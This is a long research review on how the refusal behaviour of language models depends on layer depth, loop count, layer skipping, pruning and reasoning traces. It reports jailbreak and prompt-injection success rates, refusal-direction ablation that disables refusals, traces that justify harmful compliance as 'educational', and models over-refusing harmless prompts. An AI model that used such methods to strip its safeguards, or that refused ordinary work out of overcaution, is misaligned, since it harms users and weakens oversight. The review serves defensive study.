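Llama-3.1's states probably differ slightly but consistently between harmful and safe requests from early on, enough for a probe or a trained lens to detect, and the last layers turn this small difference into a large one in the output. Ratnakar and Vats write that the model processes the two kinds of request identically until the very end, but if that were literally true, the tuned lens could not separate often-refused questions from never-refused ones around layer 11.

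In Qwen the order is reversed. The states for harmful and safe prompts diverge at 40% of depth, and the refusing word appears at about 80%. Both results can be right, because the network can represent harmful prompts differently long before it selects the words of a refusal. But the early divergence might reflect subject matter as much as safety, since harmful and safe prompts tend to cover different topics.

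### Is a harmful answer partly computed before it is withheld?

If a model initially leans towards complying and its late layers reverse this, its earlier layers should still contain traces of compliance. In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) found that the earlier layers of Llama 2 13B, a 40-layer model, often contained the beginnings of a harmful response even when the model refused. When the researchers took the output from layers after the 13th, the model began to answer 56% of a set of harmful requests, compared with 39% in normal use. They conclude that safety training creates safeguards in particular layers and leaves harmful capabilities in place elsewhere.

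The gap between 56% and 39% probably overstates the effect. The higher figure appears to count a request if the output from any of several layers began to answer it, whereas normal use gave the model one chance, so some of the additional answers may come from having more attempts. The automated judge also counted responses that only indicated willingness to answer, so neither figure measures how much help the model gave.

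Llama 2 seems to compute part of a harmful response before it refuses, but only in a limited sense. An early layer can contain a preference for an opening that leads to an answer, along with some of the knowledge the answer would use. No layer contains a finished answer that later layers hide, since each forward pass produces only one token.

That supports the idea that compliance is the default and refusal a later correction, but the evidence comes from Llama 2, a model family where this is most likely to be true. Zhao and colleagues saw refusal signals appear late in Llama 2 but early in Llama 3 and Qwen2, which leaves less room for a harmful answer to form first in those two models.

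### What a fair test would measure

To test whether refusal needs more layers, researchers would have to find the layer at which each outcome settles. A probe can't provide this. It reports the layer at which refusals and compliant answers become distinguishable, which is a single layer for both outcomes. A lens could provide it, if researchers scored each layer l by comparing two groups of opening words:

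D(l) = log P(l)(refusing openings) − log P(l)(compliant openings)

A prompt's settling layer is the earliest layer after which the sign of D no longer changes. If refusing takes more computation than complying, refused prompts should settle at later layers than accepted ones.

Adding up the probabilities within each group matters because refusals tend to open the same way, while compliant answers open in many ways. Of Qwen2.5-7B's 91 refusals on one set of harmful prompts, 87 began with the same words. A single compliant word might reach the top rank only at a late layer because the probability of complying is split among many words.

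The prompts also need to match in length, topic and format. Researchers could use pairs of prompts that differ in a word or two, one harmful and one harmless. Comparing refusals and non-refusals across repeated runs of one prompt would not work, because the activations before the first response token are the same on every run. Researchers would also need harmless prompts that the model refuses and harmful ones that it accepts, as in the work of Zhao and colleagues. Otherwise, a later settling layer could mean that the model takes longer to interpret harmful prompts, whether or not it refuses them.

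No published study appears to have made this comparison. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* comes closest, since it tracks both a refusal and an answer to the same questions. But the answer was a single letter in a different format, and each format had a separately trained lens. A letter is also unusually easy to settle on because there are only four candidates. *First Token Matters* covers both outcomes in one format, but at the start of a reasoning trace, where both begin with the same words. Even a clear difference in settling layers would only be a correlation. Showing that refusal depends on the later layers would require an experiment that removes them.

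## What happens to refusal when the model runs with less computation?

If refusing takes more computation than complying, a model that runs with less computation should stop refusing harmful requests before it loses its other abilities. Researchers have tested this by running looped models for fewer loops and by skipping or deleting layers in ordinary models. These cuts often made the models comply with more harmful requests. Many also made the models refuse more harmless requests, which the hypothesis doesn't predict.

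### Models that can run at several depths

A looped model, which researchers also call a recurrent-depth model, applies the same block of weights several times:

h(k+1) = f(h(k), x), for k = 0, …, r − 1

Here x is the input, h(k) is the model's internal state after k loops, and r is the number of loops. After the last loop, a final layer turns h(r) into probabilities for the next token. Whoever runs the model can choose r without changing any weights, and a company might well choose a low value to save money.

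Azizi and colleagues tested two families of these models. Ouro passes its state through its whole stack of layers up to four times. It comes in sizes of 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, each with a base version and a "Thinking" version that had extra reasoning training. Huginn-0125 repeats only a middle block of layers, and its developers trained it with an average of 32 repetitions.

Ouro is well suited to running at reduced depth because its developers scored its next-token predictions after every loop during training (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*). It therefore learned to produce usable text from the early loops too, whereas an ordinary model learns to produce text only from its last layer.

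### Measuring refusal at each depth

The main measure in the study is the refusal gap:

D = P(refusal | harmful prompt) − P(refusal | harmless prompt)

The researchers used 260 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, including 100 of each from a benchmark that matches the two kinds by topic. They used a guard model to check whether each answer was harmful and whether it was a refusal. They measured task ability with 120 grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark.

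To exclude broken text, the researchers discarded any answer in which more than 25% of three-word sequences repeated earlier ones or more than 2% of adjacent word pairs were the same word twice.

The researchers measured refusal in four ways to check that the result did not depend on the method. First, they let the model answer normally. Second, they stopped its reasoning at a fixed length and scored only the answer that followed. Third, they cut each prompt's answers to the same length at every depth. Fourth, without generating any text, they compared the probability of a sentence that begins to comply with the probability of a fixed refusal.

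### What happened with fewer loops

These are the results for normal answers, after the filter:

| Model | Loops | Refused harmful | Refused harmless | Refusal gap | Harmful compliance | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 4 | 88.7% | 15.0% | +0.737 | 7.9% | 78.3% |
| | 2 | 71.6% | 15.1% | +0.565 | 23.6% | 70.0% |
| | 1 | 66.4% | 40.0% | +0.264 | 27.0% | 43.3% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 4 | 87.3% | 4.6% | +0.827 | 3.8% | 77.5% |
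| | 2 | 70.5% | 6.2% | +0.644 | 20.5% | 69.2% |
| | 1 | 30.6% | 17.3% | +0.133 | 62.2% | 30.8% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 4 | 88.5% | 5.0% | +0.834 | 3.5% | 80.0% |
| | 2 | 86.2% | 6.1% | +0.801 | 5.4% | 78.3% |
| | 1 | 59.6% | 13.3% | +0.463 | 34.4% | 51.7% |

At two loops, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking's harmful compliance rose by 16.7 percentage points and its maths accuracy fell by 8.3, so refusal worsened twice as much as maths. Harmful compliance rose 5.3-fold while the model kept 89% of its maths accuracy, but comparing those two figures exaggerates the difference because the first is a ratio of failures and the second is a share of successes. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking lost very little refusal or maths accuracy at two loops.

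Azizi and colleagues compared how much of its refusal gap and how much of its maths accuracy each model kept at one loop, to test which fell faster. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking kept 16% of its refusal gap and 40% of its maths accuracy, a statistically significant difference. The other two models also kept less of their refusal gap than of their maths accuracy, but in both cases the 95% interval for the difference included zero. The one significant result comes from a small sample, because only 98 of that model's 260 answers to harmful prompts passed the filter.

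The three methods that generate text gave very similar results at two or more loops. At one loop their results differed more, but all showed a large fall in the refusal gap. The method that generates no text showed a shift towards complying with harmful prompts in both 1.4B models but no effect in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. With a larger guard model as the judge, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking's harmful compliance at one loop was 46.9% instead of 62.2%. The size of the effect therefore depends partly on the judge, but the trend was the same.

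All three models refused more harmless prompts at one loop than at four. In Ouro-1.4B, the rate rose from 15% at four loops to 40% at one. The models became worse at matching refusals to harmful prompts and answers to harmless ones. If refusals only took more computation than answers, the models should have refused both kinds of prompt less often.

### What the shallow model lacks

A probe on Ouro-1.4B-Thinking's internal state separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with a score of 0.967 after one loop and 0.986 at full depth. The other two models gave similar results. Information about whether a request was harmful was therefore present almost from the start, even though the model often failed to refuse.

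Azizi and colleagues argue that the direction behind refusal has not settled at that point. They computed a refusal direction after each loop and compared it with the one at full depth. After one loop, the cosine similarity was 0.412 in Ouro-1.4B, 0.486 in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and 0.842 in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. They write that models whose direction settles earlier keep more of their refusal behaviour. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking fits this pattern, but Ouro-1.4B-Thinking kept a much smaller share of its refusal gap than Ouro-1.4B did, despite its higher similarity.

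The interventions also give mixed support to the idea that an unsettled refusal direction explains the lost refusals. Removing the direction at full depth suppressed most refusals in Ouro-1.4B but far fewer in the two Thinking models. Adding it at one loop changed Ouro-1.4B-Thinking's gap from −0.170 to +0.220, while adding a random vector of the same length only brought the gap to −0.050. In the other two models, adding the direction raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts by similar amounts. No model gave a strong result in both tests, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

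Zhu and colleagues had already measured Ouro's safety at different depths, although Azizi and colleagues write that no earlier work had done so for a looped model. Zhu's team ran the Ouro models on 330 harmful requests with one to eight loops. Responses became safer with more loops, even beyond the four used in training. The team attributes this to the models better separating harmful prompts from harmless ones, since unsafe responses mostly came from prompts near the boundary between the two groups.

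That explanation seems to conflict with the high probe score after one loop. But Zhu and colleagues plotted the directions along which the states varied most, while the other study used a probe, which can pick up a signal that accounts for little of the variation. The signal for harm may be present but weak after one loop, and later loops may amplify it until it affects the response.

### Giving harmful requests more loops

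Ouro's built-in exit rule doesn't compensate for the problem, because it gives harmful and harmless prompts almost the same number of loops. The averages differed by at most 0.058 loops across all models and settings.

The exit rule still helped Ouro-1.4B, which had a refusal gap of +0.703 with about 46% of full computation, compared with an estimated +0.466 if every prompt had received the same number of loops. The two Thinking models showed no comparable benefit. In Ouro-1.4B, the rule may have given extra loops to the prompts that needed them, whether or not those prompts were harmful.

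Azizi and colleagues tested more directly whether refusing takes more computation than complying. They simulated a system that already knew which prompts were harmful, and chose the best number of loops for harmful prompts and the best number for harmless ones, within a fixed average. If refusals needed more loops than answers, giving harmful prompts more loops should have widened the gap considerably. On Ouro-1.4B, the gap changed by between −0.060 and +0.111 compared with using the same number of loops for every prompt. Harmless prompts also needed the later loops, because the model often refused them when it ran fewer.

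Choosing a depth separately for each prompt did much better, giving a gap of +0.896 with an average of 1.5 loops, compared with +0.712 at full depth. No real system could do this, because the simulation chose each depth after seeing the model's responses at all four. Still, the result shows that for most prompts Ouro-1.4B gave the right response at some depth, often a shallow one.

### Do more loops always make a model safer?

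Huginn also refused less when it ran with less computation, but only after severe cuts. The released model already complied with 45.5% of harmful prompts at full depth, so Azizi and colleagues trained it to refuse. The trained model complied with 3.1% of harmful prompts at the full 32 loops, 4.0% at eight loops and 19.4% at four. The study gives no maths scores for Huginn at these depths, so it doesn't show whether refusal fell before task ability did.

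The evidence on jailbreaks conflicts. In *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested the base versions of Ouro with three automated attacks. More loops reduced harmful responses to plain requests but could increase them under attack. In the 2.6B model, attacks succeeded most often at three loops. After standard safety training, the 1.4B model resisted attacks well at two loops but much less well at three and four. One possible reason is that a model follows a jailbreak's instructions more competently when it runs more loops.

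Azizi and colleagues found the opposite with a role-play jailbreak on Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. Harmful compliance rose from 71.7% at four loops to 83.0% at one. The two studies used different versions of the models and different attacks, so it is hard to say why they disagree. Still, more computation doesn't guarantee more refusal.

### Removing layers from ordinary models

To test whether the effect was specific to loops, Azizi and colleagues removed layers from Qwen3-1.7B, a dense model of similar size. With half its layers removed, the model solved less than 1% of the maths problems but refused 93.8% of harmful prompts and 98.4% of harmless ones. It kept refusing long after it had lost its other abilities, but its refusals no longer depended on whether the prompt was harmful.

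A model this badly damaged is a poor comparison, so the researchers also made smaller cuts. With two of its 28 layers removed, Qwen3-1.7B kept 62% of its maths accuracy and 89% of its refusal gap. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave a similar result with one layer removed. Maths accuracy suffered more than refusal in both models, which is the reverse of the order in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and counts against the cost hypothesis.

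The filter makes the reversal look stronger than it is, because the refusal gap counts only answers that passed it, while the maths score counts all answers. Only 35% of the damaged Qwen3 model's answers to harmful prompts passed. With one layer removed, 98% passed, and the difference between the two abilities was no longer significant.

Training probably explains part of the contrast between looped and dense models. Ouro was trained to predict text after every loop, so it can still solve maths problems with two loops. A dense model isn't trained to predict text from its earlier layers, and removing even a few layers damages its ability to write.

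### Skipping layers token by token

Some systems skip layers selectively and train a dense model to work without them. Li and Harris tested two that are based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. FlexiDepth can skip any layer from 17 to 32, while DiffSkip skips only a layer's feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. The original model gave unsafe responses to 8.33% of harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, compared with 41.67% for FlexiDepth and 31.25% for DiffSkip. Maths accuracy changed much less, falling from 70.4% to 65.7% for FlexiDepth and 63.3% for DiffSkip.

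FlexiDepth provides better evidence than DiffSkip. On WildJailbreak, 92% of DiffSkip's responses fell into repetition, compared with 4% of FlexiDepth's. The study did not filter out low-quality text, so some responses that the judge counted as unsafe may have been of no use to anyone.

The researchers then restored FlexiDepth's skipped layers during prompt processing, while it wrote its response, or during both:

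| Layers restored | Unsafe responses, WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7% | 12.0% |
| During prompt processing | 9.6% | 27.6% |
| While writing | 36.4% | 4.8% |
| Both | 7.6% | 7.2% |

Restoring the skipped layers during both prompt processing and writing brought the unsafe rate back to about that of the original model, which is good evidence that skipping them had raised it. On all four sets of harmful prompts, restoring layers during prompt processing helped more than restoring them during writing, which suggests that much of the computation behind refusal happens while the model processes the request. But restoring layers only during prompt processing also more than doubled refusals of harmless prompts, so some of the improvement came from refusing more in general.

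The choice of layer also mattered. In a test where FlexiDepth's unsafe rate started at 50.0%, restoring only layer 18 or only layer 20 during prompt processing reduced it to 21.9%. Restoring layer 23 reduced it to 46.9%, restoring layer 32 had no effect, and restoring some layers made the model less safe. Each change restored one layer, so the amount of computation can't explain the differences.

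A probe for harmful intent already scored 0.946 at layer 16. The model gave harmful answers to 62 of 200 harmful prompts, even though a probe at layer 20 had classified those 62 as harmful. Skipping one later layer turned a refusal into harmful compliance in six cases and left 170 other refusals unchanged.

### A router trained for safety

Li and Harris also built their own layer-skipping system, SafeDepth. It adds a small router that decides, for each token and layer, whether to run the layer or replace it with a small adapter. They first trained the router and adapters to save computation while preserving output quality. They then looked for routing changes that turned unsafe responses into safe ones and trained the router to favour those changes.

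The first stage alone left an unsafe rate of 46.8% on WildJailbreak. The second reduced it to 30.2% and used only about 5% more computation. Compared with FlexiDepth, the finished system was safer, used 24.5% less computation on these prompts and scored about one percentage point higher in maths.

It was still far less safe than the original model, which had an unsafe rate of 8.33%. The original also used less computation on WildJailbreak, about 4.0 trillion operations per request compared with 5.3 trillion for SafeDepth and 7.1 trillion for FlexiDepth. Its responses averaged 123 tokens, compared with 252 for SafeDepth and 358 for FlexiDepth. A model that skips layers does less work per token, but it can use more computation in total if it writes a long harmful answer where the original would have written a short refusal. On maths problems, where response lengths were similar, SafeDepth used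 29.7% less computation than the original.

### Pruning and quantisation

Pruning, which permanently removes some of a model's weights, can compromise safety while barely reducing computation. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that removing as little as 3% of a model's parameters can be enough. The paper's own method identifies and keeps the parts of the network that support refusal. At the same computational budget, it produced refusal rates up to 50% higher than a standard pruning method did.

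Pruning can also increase refusal. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) removed weights involved in producing harmful responses. Safety-trained models refused more often afterwards, while models without safety training refused less. If refusal depended mainly on the amount of computation, removing weights from the safety-trained models should not have increased it.

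Quantisation stores weights with fewer bits, which makes the arithmetic less precise without removing any layers. According to Azizi and colleagues, Hong and colleagues found that quantisation and pruning affected measures of trustworthiness much more than the ability to predict text. Many kinds of disturbance may therefore weaken refusal, possibly including running fewer loops or skipping layers.

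The fragility seems to depend partly on how developers train the model. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, gradually removed the neurons most important for safety while continuing to train the model, so that other parts learned to support refusal. The resulting models resisted pruning much better, and the success rates of some attacks fell by up to 90%.

### Was refusal trained at only one depth?

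Azizi and colleagues propose a similar explanation for looped models. Standard safety training scores only the output of the last loop, so nothing requires refusal to work at earlier ones. If this is right, refusal fails at earlier loops because of how the model was trained, and we can infer little from that failure about how much computation refusing needs.

They tested this on Ouro-1.4B with 1,200 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 1,200 ordinary examples, half of them maths problems. In one version, they computed the training loss only after the final loop. In another, they picked a loop at random for each example. A third weighted all the loops according to the model's exit rule. The table gives the results when each model ran for a single loop:

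| Safety training | Refused harmful | Refused harmless | Refusal gap | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 66.4% | 40.0% | +0.264 | 43.3% |
| Final loop only | 98.3% | 86.5% | +0.118 | 31.7% |
| Weighted by exit rule | 99.1% | 92.6% | +0.066 | 31.7% |
| Random loop | 98.4% | 58.5% | +0.399 | 30.0% |

Training on the final loop also affected the first loop, where the model then refused almost everything. One loop is therefore evidently enough computation to produce a refusal. Refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones is harder, and training at random depths made the model much better at it.

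Random-depth training kept its advantage when the researchers repeated the training with three random seeds. The average one-loop gap was +0.430 for random-depth training and +0.066 for final-loop training. After random-depth training, the model kept a larger share of its refusal gap than of its maths accuracy in all three runs, although the difference was significant in only one. The model no longer lost refusal first, which is strong evidence that the original order came at least partly from training.

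Training did not fully remove the effect of depth. In the run shown in the table, the gap at one loop was still only half the gap of +0.797 at four loops. More computation seems to help the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones well enough to respond correctly. But the same is true of maths, and neither fact shows that refusing takes more computation than answering.

The results on Huginn were less favourable. Random-depth training kept harmful compliance at or below 4.0% at every depth, but from four loops upwards it produced a smaller refusal gap than final-loop training (+0.532 versus +0.570 at full depth). Some of the added safety at four loops therefore came with more refusals of harmless prompts.

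Wang and colleagues tried a related method on Ouro, averaging the training loss over all four depths, and found no improvement over standard training. Attacks on the 1.4B model succeeded 21.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% after standard training. This only partly conflicts with the random-depth result, because the three training methods in the table also led to almost identical rates of harmful compliance, at about 1%, and differed in how many harmless prompts the model refused. Wang and colleagues reduced the success rate of attacks to 4.6% with a more elaborate method, which gives the later loops their own small sets of trainable parameters and trains on labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe.

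## Does reasoning before the answer make refusal more reliable?

A reasoning model can use more computation on a request by writing a longer reasoning trace before it answers. If refusing takes more computation than complying, longer traces should make refusal more reliable. Reasoning might also help by letting the model detect a trick in the prompt, or draft an answer and check it, before it responds.

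The results so far are mixed. More reasoning mostly made attacks less successful in tests of OpenAI's early reasoning models, but turning reasoning on mostly made attacks more successful in tests of smaller open models.

### More reasoning in OpenAI's o1 models

In January 2025, OpenAI published *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*, in which Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested o1-preview and o1-mini at several levels of reasoning. They changed the level with the same setting that improves the models' performance on ordinary tasks, and did not train the models against the attacks. For most tasks they also varied the attacker's resources, such as prompt length or number of attempts, and measured how often the attacker succeeded.

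Many of the tasks did not involve refusing. In one group, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. In another task, the attacker hid instructions in a web page the model was reading. The researchers preferred these tasks because nobody can dispute whether the attacker succeeded. With enough reasoning, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero on most of them.

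One of the maths results shows that a tight limit on computation can block an attack as well as help it, because complying with the attacker can take computation too. When the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the correct answer, the attack failed at the lowest levels of reasoning. Its success rate rose as reasoning increased, then fell towards zero at higher levels. Zaremba and colleagues think that at the lowest levels the model had too little computation to follow the attacker's instructions.

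To test refusal, the researchers combined 60 prompts that violated OpenAI's policies with 35 known jailbreaks, and scored the models on the worst 10% of their responses to each prompt. The scores improved almost steadily with more reasoning. Because every prompt violated the policies, we can't tell from the scores whether the models got better at recognising harm or just refused more requests of every kind.

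In a separate test, 40 people attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers then tried those prompts on the other four levels:

| Level of reasoning | Lowest | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
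| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The lowest level was clearly the weakest on both measures. The gains above it were uneven. People needed about the same number of attempts at each of the three middle levels, and the top three levels differed by only one or two prompts out of 80 on the second measure. People still found successful attacks at every level.

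An automated attacker that could reword a harmful request up to 25 times usually succeeded within a few attempts, however much the model reasoned. The researchers attribute this to their scoring. Rewording often removed the harmful intent and left a question that OpenAI's policies allow the model to answer, but the grader still compared the response with the original request. They argue that reasoning helps a model apply a clear rule to an unfamiliar case, but can't make up for a rule that is vague or that the model doesn't know.

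At all but the lowest reasoning level, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical cases. Zaremba and colleagues suspect that the model was stuck in unproductive loops. But a confusing prompt could cause both long reasoning and a failure, so this doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the failures.

### Turning reasoning on in open models

*The Cost of Thinking* (Yang, 2026) compared nine models with and without reasoning ("thinking mode"). The tests used 520 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, two standard benchmarks, along with four kinds of automated attack. An attack counted as successful only if three other language models all judged the output harmful.

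The Qwen3 models give the fairest comparison, because the same weights can run with thinking on or off. These are the success rates for GCG, a widely used automated attack:

| Model | AdvBench, off | AdvBench, on | HarmBench, off | HarmBench, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 73.3% | 90.2% | 79.5% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.6% | 33.3% | 26.0% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.0% | 6.2% | 18.5% | 25.5% |
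| Qwen3-8B | 0.8% | 9.2% | 13.0% | 26.0% |

Across four attacks, four model sizes and two benchmarks, thinking raised the attack success rate in 29 of 32 comparisons, lowered it in two and left it unchanged in one. The figures for one attack look unreliable because its results on the two benchmarks match to within 0.1 percentage points at every model size, which is very unlikely with different prompts. Without that attack, thinking still raised the success rate in 21 of 24 comparisons.

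The paper's results for two DeepSeek models show much larger differences, but they are weaker evidence. Thinking can't be turned off in these models, so Yang compared them with other companies' chat models. GCG succeeded 39.0% of the time on AdvBench against DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 0.2% of the time against Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The two models had very different safety training, which could easily explain most of that gap.

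The scoring may also have exaggerated the effect of thinking. Yang's discussion of how he detected harmful output suggests that he scored the reasoning trace along with the final answer. If so, the judges had more text in which to find something harmful when thinking mode was on.

When an attack succeeded, the trace often included a statement that the request was illegal or unethical, followed by a justification for answering it for educational purposes. Successful attacks also tended to have very long traces, much like the longest cases in OpenAI's study. In *Thinking Hard, Going Misaligned*, Yan, Xu and He (2025) found that models became more responsive to malicious requests in thinking mode. Fine-tuning on maths had a similar effect, which suggests that training a model to reason can weaken refusal even when the training data are harmless.

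### Can both results be true?

The two studies conflict on whether reasoning in general makes refusal more reliable, but OpenAI varied how much its models reasoned, while Yang turned reasoning on and off. Both results could be true of the same model if a little reasoning weakens refusal and a lot strengthens it. They could also both be true if the effect depends on how developers trained the model.

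In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) provide evidence for the second possibility. They tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B on 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they generated 32 responses with reasoning and 32 without, and recorded whether most responses in each set were refusals.

For 70 to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt, reasoning didn't change whether the model refused. Reasoning made Qwen3, Olmo and Phi more likely to comply with both harmful and harmless prompts, and made GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, more likely to refuse both. So no model got better at both refusing harmful prompts and complying with harmless ones.

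The result for Qwen3 agrees with Yang's, and the result for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B agrees with OpenAI's study of o1. But GPT-OSS-20B also refused harmless prompts more often, so part of o1's improvement on harmful prompts may have come from refusing more in general.

These results count against the hypothesis that refusing takes more computation than complying. If refusal depended on the computation in the reasoning trace, removing the trace should have made all four models refuse less, but three of them refused more. However, some of these models always reason in normal use, so an empty trace may be unlike anything in their training.

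### Where in the trace does the decision fall?

If a model decides before it starts reasoning, the rest of the trace can do little for safety. The experiment in which Yamaguchi and colleagues sampled several responses from each trace also shows how much the trace matters in each model. They scored each response from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance, and added 500 borderline prompts to their main set because GPT-OSS-20B refused so much of it. The table gives the average standard deviation of the scores:

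| Model | Responses to the same prompt | Responses from the same trace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the trace removed about half of the variation in the two DeepSeek models and nearly all of it in GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-20B had little variation to begin with, since it refused most prompts every time.

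The researchers tested where in the trace the outcome settled, using 32 prompts per model for which different traces led to different outcomes. They cut each trace after every sentence and had the model finish it ten times from each cut. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the variation in outcomes fell sharply near the start, often after a single sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it fell gradually over the whole trace. Because the researchers chose only prompts where the trace affected the outcome, these results don't measure how often it does.

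They then looked more closely at opening sentences. For one request about identity theft, they took five openings from the Llama-based model's own traces and generated 15 completions from each. The openings had very similar meanings, but their average compliance scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.98. Across several requests, openings that described a user asking for something harmful usually led to refusal, while openings that framed the task as the model's own often led to compliance. The same sentences had broadly similar effects in the Qwen-based model, which was trained on the same DeepSeek-R1 output. In models that don't reason before answering, the first words of the response have a similar influence.

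Ri and colleagues could predict the outcome even earlier, using a probe trained on the last layer's activations at the first token of the trace. The probe predicted whether the model would eventually refuse with scores of 0.84 to 0.95, where chance is 0.5. A control that used only the token's identity did little better than chance. In probes trained at earlier positions, the signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply at the end. That fits the evidence from ordinary chat models that refusal forms at the template tokens after the user's message.

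This is compatible with the finding that different traces from one prompt can lead to different outcomes, because the two studies measured different things. The activations at the first token depend only on the prompt and that token, so the probe makes the same prediction for two traces that share both. It can identify which prompts a model tends to refuse, but not which of those two traces will end in a refusal. It is probably the case that the prompt determines the outcome most of the time and the trace determines it in the rest.

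Ri and colleagues go further and argue that reasoning mostly completes a decision that the model has already made. They cut traces to between 20% and 100% of their length and generated eight responses from each fragment. If q is the share of those responses that refused, the disagreement among them is

V = 4q(1 − q),

which is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly. The average was below 0.2 even for the shortest fragments. A split of seven to one already gives 0.44, so more than half of the fragments must have produced eight matching outcomes.

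The description suggests that the model had to answer as soon as the researchers cut the trace. If so, agreement among the eight responses shows only that the fragment determined the immediate answer, not that further reasoning would have left it unchanged. For example, if a trace led to eight refusals when cut at 20% and eight compliant answers at full length, the disagreement would be zero both times even though the answer had reversed.

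Their sentence-level test deals with this better. They had other language models mark each sentence of a trace as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neutral. Between 15 and 34% of traces switched between refusal and compliance at least once. For each switch, the researchers generated 100 responses from the point in the trace just before it and 100 from the point just after it. Between 71 and 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the refusal rate, and about three-quarters came when at least 95% of responses already had the same outcome. When a switch did have a significant effect, it was in the expected direction 87 to 98% of the time. This suggests that reasoning about safety can change the outcome in these models, but rarely does.

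### What happens at the first token of the trace

*First Token Matters* compares three reasoning models, all distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with ordinary chat models from the same families. The researchers took a refusal vector v(l) from each layer of the chat model and measured how far the activations h(l, t) at token t pointed along it, averaged over all L layers:

S(t) = (1/L) Σ h(l, t) · v(l)

The reasoning model and the chat model had fairly close scores while processing a harmful prompt. At the first generated token, the reasoning model's score dropped while the chat model's stayed high. The gap widened in all three pairs, each tested on 100 harmful prompts, by a normalised 20% to 189%.

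Much of the drop may reflect how these models begin to reason, with a word such as "Okay", rather than a decision to comply. The same paper's logit lens results showed that late layers suppress typical refusal words at this point even when the model goes on to refuse. One of the models also showed a noticeable drop on harmless prompts. The drop is compatible with the probe results too, because a probe can detect differences between prompts even if the refusal signal falls for all of them.

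Changing the first token of the reasoning trace still had a large effect. When the researchers made each trace begin with the word "Safety", the rate of harmful responses to one set of prompts fell from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7-billion-parameter model. Safety phrases of up to eight tokens worked no better overall. The researchers also trained a single artificial token. In the 8-billion-parameter model, placing it at the start of the reasoning reduced harmful responses to 2.2%, while a token trained the same way for the front of the prompt left them at 41.9%.

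These gains came with more refusals of harmless prompts. With the trained token, refusals on XSTest rose from 5.2% to 11.6% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 13.2% to 37.2% in the 7-billion-parameter one.

Yamaguchi and colleagues computed one refusal direction from the tokens at the end of the prompt and another from the tokens of the reasoning trace. The two were not very similar, which suggests that more than one direction contributes to refusal. On 487 test prompts, removing the trace direction reduced GPT-OSS-20B's refusal rate from 93.4% to 3.5%, and removing the prompt direction reduced it to 7.0%.

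The results were less uniform on 24 prompts that all four models had always refused. Removing the trace direction raised the Llama-based DeepSeek model's average compliance score to 0.89, compared with 0.29 for the prompt direction. In the other three models, removing the prompt direction had a slightly larger effect. The researchers removed each direction at every layer and token, so these results can't show at what point refusal is determined.

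### Amount, content or training?

OpenAI's tests are still the best evidence that the amount of reasoning matters, because they varied it within the same model. The evidence is strongest for tasks with clear rules, and in the human tests, breaking the model took about twice as many attempts at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest. In the four open models, Ri and colleagues found that making a model reason past its natural stopping point did not make later reasoning more influential. Researchers have also found that the refusal signal weakens as a model writes more reasoning unrelated to the harmful request. Longer reasoning therefore helps only if the added reasoning considers whether to refuse.

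The effect of reasoning on refusal seems to depend on the content of the reasoning. A single word at the start of the trace greatly reduced harmful responses in the DeepSeek models, though it adds almost no computation. Two opening sentences of similar length can also lead to opposite outcomes. The amount of computation can't easily explain either result.

However, safety-related content doesn't reliably improve the model's judgement. When Ri and colleagues started the trace with a short safety reminder, Olmo's harmful compliance fell from 70.6% to 30.7%, but its refusals of harmless prompts rose from 21.2% to 49.1%. Its refusal gap increased from +0.08 to +0.20, so it separated the two kinds of prompt somewhat better. In Phi, the same reminder reduced harmful compliance from 47.3% to 31.9% but raised refusals of harmless prompts from 38.5% to 71.9%. Its gap fell from +0.14 to −0.04, so it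 refused harmless prompts slightly more often than harmful ones.

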